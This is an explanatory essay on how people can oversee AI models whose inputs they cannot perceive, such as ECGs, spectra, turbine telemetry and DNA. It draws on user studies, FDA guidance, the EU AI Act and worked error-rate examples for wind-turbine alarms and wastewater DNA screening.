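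In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) asked 39 people, including mushroom experts and students, to think aloud about explanations of a model that separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The experts interpreted the charts mainly through their knowledge of species. Some skipped charts they didn't understand and talked about mushroom biology, while others refused to interpret the charts because the data were not enough to identify a species. Their refusal was a useful criticism of the model that the students were less equipped to make. The students used the explanations to learn about the model, but mostly found them insufficient. Both groups would probably find spectra or telemetry harder to interpret, because mushrooms are much more familiar.

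Experts can also rely too much on their own judgement. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system used heart-ultrasound measurements to identify every case of a severely narrowed valve. Without its advice, cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of these cases. Their reports changed little after they saw the advice, particularly those of the most experienced. The study shows why researchers need to count the right outputs that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, although it did not test explanations.

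Novices usually gain more from AI advice because they have more room to improve. The novice ECG readers who diagnosed first gained 18 percentage points from the AI's diagnosis, while the experts gained 2. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotated chest X-rays significantly helped doctors who were not radiologists but helped radiologists only slightly. But novices have little to compare a heat map with, and in the knee experiment the less specialized radiologists lost 11 points when the maps were added, while the subspecialists lost 5.

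Experts can reject an AI's heat map more easily when they can see the input themselves. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers disagreed with an AI's heat maps of X-rays 45.8 per cent of the time. A radiographer can see that a highlighted patch of bone looks normal, but it is much harder to see whether a highlighted part of a spectrum does.

Training can teach people to read some patterns, as the short lesson on retinal photographs did, but only after researchers have found those patterns. All seven EEG users who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying EEG patterns after working with the model, but nobody had told them which of their answers were right. Only a test without the model could show whether they had learned the patterns or just become comfortable with its advice.

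Learning to read a signal is also different from learning to catch a model's errors. To learn to catch errors, people need to practise on cases where the model is wrong and find out afterwards that it was. In the ECG experiment, the researchers gave correct advice and a correct explanation in each of the first five cases so that early mistakes would not put readers off. Training for overseers could include errors from the start. At Iberdrola, brake pads fail only about once a month, so analysts would have to practise on historical cases.

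## What oversight can rest on in laboratories, clinics and plants

Practice on past errors can make people better at judging a model's outputs, but no amount of it will let them perceive DNA or an embedding. A sceptic could conclude that nobody really oversees these models, and argue as follows:

1. To oversee a decision, a person must be able to judge the reasons for it.
2. To judge a reason, a person must be able to perceive what it refers to.
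3. Nobody can perceive the inputs that these models' reasons refer to.
4. So nobody oversees these models' decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Judging a model by its record

People can oversee a model without being able to read its inputs. A hospital director who can't read an ECG can still oversee cardiologists by following what happens to their patients. The director could oversee a model that estimates potassium from ECGs the same way, by comparing its estimates with later blood tests and withdrawing it if it is often wrong.

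The strongest objection to relying on a model's track record is that it is weak evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions. Suppose a model was right about 97 per cent of 10,000 tissue samples, 200 of which came from a new spectrometer. It could have been right about 99 per cent of the other samples and wrong about all 200 from the new spectrometer, because 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97. In that case, accuracy would fall to zero if the hospital moved all its work to the new spectrometer. The hospital could find this problem by calculating accuracy separately for each instrument, but only after the model had processed enough samples from the new one.

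Records also build up slowly when the important events are rare. If brake pads fail once a month and a model predicts nine of the first ten failures, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate runs from about 56 per cent to over 99 per cent. Those ten months of data may come from turbines the company has since modified.

A good track record doesn't show whether today's output is right, either. But a cardiologist can check a single potassium estimate with a blood test, without knowing the model's reasons. A hospital that tested every patient wouldn't need the model, but it can test a random sample instead. The sample is likely to reveal common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 5 per cent of the estimates are badly wrong, 100 randomly chosen blood tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one bad estimate (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If only 0.1 per cent are badly wrong, the chance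 is about 10 per cent.

### Judging through instruments and pictures

The second premise would rule out a lot of ordinary medicine. Nobody can perceive potassium in blood, yet doctors routinely judge whether a high level is a good reason to start treatment. They can do so because technicians calibrate the instrument that measures it with solutions of known concentration.

The sceptic can answer that people have no other way to measure the 17th number in an embedding, or a feature that nobody has named. The premise fails for temperatures, peaks and fragment lengths, which people can measure by other means, but it still has force for quantities that exist only inside a model.

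As for the third premise, renderings such as an ECG trace give people partial access to the inputs, but a model may still rely on detail too fine for the drawn line to show.

People can oversee these decisions, but they often can't judge an output by inspecting its input. They have to rely on other measurements and on tests that others ran earlier, and both are scarcest just after conditions change.

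### Medical software in the United States

A rule in American law resembles the sceptic's first premise. Software that advises clinicians avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, including that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

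Most medical models discussed here fail a different criterion, because they analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns. The FDA counts ECG waveforms and genetic sequences as patterns. A single blood glucose lab result is ordinary medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings are a pattern. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a regulated device. The criterion covers X-rays too, so it doesn't depend on whether people can perceive the input.

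In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA treats software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours more strictly than software that uses the same information to predict the risk over a longer period.

For software that might meet the criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or corrupted patient data. Much of this information concerns the model's record, so even an "independent review" involves more than judging the reasons for one recommendation.

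Separate draft guidance from January 2025, on managing AI devices throughout their use, addresses new conditions. According to MedTech Dive, the draft covers monitoring after deployment, and an FDA official said that developers should validate their algorithms in the population the device is meant for. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda for planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

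Updates to a model can also create new conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can agree a plan with the FDA for future changes. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements, which should catch an update that makes the model less accurate. They could miss one that leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the model rely on different evidence, as the two networks for oesophageal tissue seemed to.

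### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organizations that use the system, such as hospitals and power companies. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must tell them how accurate it is and what circumstances could change that. When appropriate, the instructions must also specify what input data the system needs. They must describe any technical means of explaining the output only "where applicable".

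The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Nothing on this list requires a person to perceive the input or verify the model's reason for each output. A plant might meet much of the list with good instructions, a second sensor and a stop button. An output is harder to interpret correctly if it depends on a feature that nobody has named. A provider also cannot assume that an explanation will protect people from automation bias, since explanations increased it in the ECG and knee-scan experiments.

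Article 14 requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. The rule makes sense for faces because two people can each compare the photographs. It would help less with spectra, because an error in a heat map would probably mislead both chemists who look at it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, record keeping and accuracy. Article 14 particularly targets the risks that persist when these requirements are applied. An overseer is therefore meant to be an additional safeguard for a model that is already well tested.

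Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. They would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The position in December 2026 is:

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Organizations must support their staff's AI literacy | Now |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in the electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
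| Articles 13 and 14, for products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Similar requirements for AI safety components in machinery, which the Commission must add to the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Similar requirements for AI safety components in aviation | When the Commission adopts the relevant aviation rules |

The July law also weakened the literacy duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

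In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. If an airline uses such a model to detect engine faults from telemetry, its detailed duties will therefore come from aviation law.

Older systems are largely exempt from the high-risk requirements. A manufacturer that first sells a diagnostic spectrometer with a built-in model in 2027 can keep selling new units of the same type after August 2028 without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

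Some industrial models may not count as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. Under the new definition, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant only to optimize performance doesn't serve a safety function. A model that predicts worn brake pads on a wind turbine is meant to save money and reduce downtime, but a missed failure arguably endangers the turbine. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples to help companies decide.

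### From a turbine alarm to an inspection

At Iberdrola, the energy company that worked with Zytek, a brake-pad warning passes through several groups. Data analysts see the model's output first and choose whether to do nothing, mention the turbine in a monthly report, or send an urgent alert. Turbine engineers then decide whether the turbine needs an inspection, and the team at the wind farm hires contractors to climb it. These decisions usually take days.

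The warning comes from a series of classifiers, which use the same sensor data to predict whether the brake pad is in a failed state now or will be in 5 days, 10 days and so on up to 30. Suppose the classifiers predict failure at 10 and 15 days but normal operation at 20 days and beyond. A worn pad can't recover, so this makes sense only if somebody replaces it between days 15 and 20. The classifiers may have learned that crews usually replace failed pads quickly, or their predictions may be inconsistent because each was trained separately. In Zytek's trial, predictions changed from failure to normal for nine of the 20 turbines, but Zytek had chosen the turbines for variety, so the pattern may be much less common in general.

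In an afternoon, an analyst can check the original signals for a sensor stuck at one value, a gap in the data or a sudden jump. The analyst can also compare the turbine with its neighbours, which run in much the same wind, and look up when a crew last replaced the pad. A pad replaced last week is unlikely to be worn out, although the crew may have fitted it badly.

The analyst can't find out in an afternoon how often warnings like this one are right. Somebody has to measure that beforehand. Suppose the company has 500 turbines, one of which will have a brake-pad failure in the next month. The model catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy turbines (made-up numbers). It will flag an average of 0.9 failing turbines and about 10 healthy ones, so the chance that a flagged turbine is failing is:

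0.9 / (0.9 + 10) = 8 per cent

If contractors climbed every flagged turbine, they would make about 12 climbs for each worn pad they found. Suppose the company has a separate brake sensor that confirms 80 per cent of the real faults and 10 per cent of the false alarms. Of the turbines that the model flags and the sensor confirms, 0.72 / (0.72 + 1.0) = 42 per cent are failing. Climbing only those turbines avoids most of the wasted climbs, but the company then catches 72 per cent of failures instead of 90.

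Before relying on the model, the company should measure these error rates for each prediction period, using turbines from wind farms that weren't in the training data. It should decide how high the predicted risk must be to justify a climb, and who can order one. If analysts will see attribution scores, someone should first check that the attribution method can find a fault planted in similar data.

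A contractor who reaches the brake can determine whether the pad is worn by measuring its thickness with a gauge. The company should record the result even if the pad is fine. But if contractors measure pads only on flagged turbines, the company won't learn about worn pads that the model missed until they fail. Crews could also measure the pads whenever they climb a turbine for another reason, which would add little cost.

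These checks don't work when an alarm leaves only seconds to respond. If a turbine's rotor starts to spin too fast, the operator has no time to compare signals or look up records. The safest arrangement is a separate automatic brake that engages at a fixed speed, whatever the model predicts. People can oversee that brake only in advance, by choosing the speed and testing the mechanism.

### Supports that don't depend on reading the input

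The turbine example relies on several kinds of evidence that don't require anybody to interpret the model's 300 features. Laboratories and clinics can use similar supports, and each has its own blind spots:

| Support | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor or second assay (laboratory test) | Wrong outputs in the cases tested | Errors that affect both measurements |
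| Physical limits | Impossible outputs and dangerous actions | Wrong outputs that look normal |
| Alerts for unfamiliar data | Inputs unlike the training data | Familiar-looking inputs whose meaning has changed |
| Staged deployment | Frequent errors, before they affect many people | Rare errors and conditions that haven't occurred yet |
| Logging | Repeated errors and gradual declines, after they begin | The first error, and causes that nobody recorded |
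| Offline audit by a specialist | Systematic reliance on the wrong evidence | One-off errors and changes since the audit |

A second measurement is the most valuable because it tests the output itself, but it has to be independent of the first. If two blood tests each miss 5 per cent of cases for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of the blood samples stand too long before processing, which makes both tests fail. Each test still misses 5 per cent overall, but both now miss about 2.1 per cent, more than eight times as many. A hospital should take a fresh blood sample for the second test if it can.

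Physical limits are easy to apply and understand. If a model estimates a living patient's potassium at 40 millimoles per litre, about ten times the normal level, a simple rule can reject the estimate. If the true level is a dangerous 6.4 and the model estimates 4.4, the rule won't catch the error, because 4.4 is a plausible level. Limits can also restrict what a system does. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage of the AI Act that calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system can't override. The turbine's automatic brake is an example.

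An alert for unfamiliar data needs a measure of how unusual an input is. A hospital could use the heartbeat network that compressed each beat into 80 numbers, and flag any beat that the network rebuilds with ten times its usual error. This would help most with new conditions, where the track record is weakest. But a new drug could change how potassium affects the ECG without making the trace look unusual. The network would then rebuild the beat accurately and the hospital would get no alert, even though the potassium estimate could be badly wrong.

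Blake and colleagues handled unfamiliar data another way, by giving their DNA-detecting network a "dustbin" class for junk spectra. They made artificial training examples for this class by adding noise, shifts and random peaks to the spectrum of a bare steel slide. A network trained this way may recognize when the laser has missed the sample and hit the slide. But it hasn't been trained to reject spectra from an unfamiliar disease or a contaminated reagent, so it may confidently assign them to one of the ordinary classes.

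Staged deployment usually begins with the model running alongside the existing procedure without influencing decisions. The organization then lets it advise people at one site before using it more widely. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in the first 300 outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 correct outputs are good evidence that the error rate isn't much above 1 per cent, but only in similar conditions. A wind company's summer trial, for example, doesn't show how well the model works in icy conditions.

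Logs let people work out later what went wrong, and Article 13 will require providers to explain how to collect and interpret them where relevant. Logs should record the raw input, which instrument was used and the software version, as well as the output. Suppose a hospital discovers in March that a spectrometer has been faulty since January. If it kept the raw spectra, it can identify the affected patients and check whether a corrected model gives different results, but if it kept only the diagnoses, it may have to call everybody back.

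An offline auditor has time for tests too slow for an overseer to run during a shift, such as planting peaks, removing features and comparing instruments, but still can't examine everything. Blake and colleagues considered it impractical to inspect the explanation for every spectrum, so they averaged the attribution maps within each class. An average shows what the model usually relies on. If the model relies on an instrument glitch in one of the 200 spectra in a class, that spectrum contributes only 0.5 per cent of the average map, and the auditor probably won't notice.

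### Screening DNA for biosecurity

Some laboratories sequence the mixed DNA in samples such as wastewater and screen it for genes of concern, traditionally with software that compares it with databases of known genes. Guntoro and colleagues suggest using their probes of the DNA model Evo 2 as a fast, inexpensive first screen. The work began at a hackathon and is still at an early stage.

An overseer here depends on the model even more than a cardiologist does, because nobody can tell by looking whether a DNA fragment is harmless, and there is no patient whose later health might reveal a mistake.

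Guntoro and colleagues tested their antibiotic-resistance probe on simulated short DNA fragments that included realistic sequencing errors. Without retraining, the probe ranked them about as well as it had ranked longer stretches of DNA, with an AUC of 0.90. This could let laboratories screen samples before the slow work of piecing the fragments together. Half of the test fragments came from resistance genes, but genes of concern are likely to be much rarer in real samples, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, as they did in the turbine example.

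A flag should therefore lead to a second test before any public warning. Guntoro and colleagues mention an existing program that can reconstruct the DNA around a suspicious fragment, which would give a specialist more to compare with the databases.

The laboratory also has to set the alarm threshold correctly. The probe's scores for short fragments were on a different scale from its scores for longer stretches, so Guntoro and colleagues chose a separate threshold for the fragments. A laboratory that used the wrong threshold could get far too many flags or far too few, and the software might not warn of the problem.

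Missed genes are harder to find, because nobody normally looks at the fragments that the probe doesn't flag. An auditor could add records of well-known resistance genes to the data file, without telling the operators, and count how many the probe flags. The laboratory could also run a database search on a random sample of the unflagged fragments. Neither check is much help with unknown genes, because the probe may miss the same genes that the databases lack. For antibiotic resistance, a laboratory can sometimes find out whether the bacteria are resistant by trying to grow them in the presence of the drug, but only if the sample still contains living bacteria that can grow in a laboratory.
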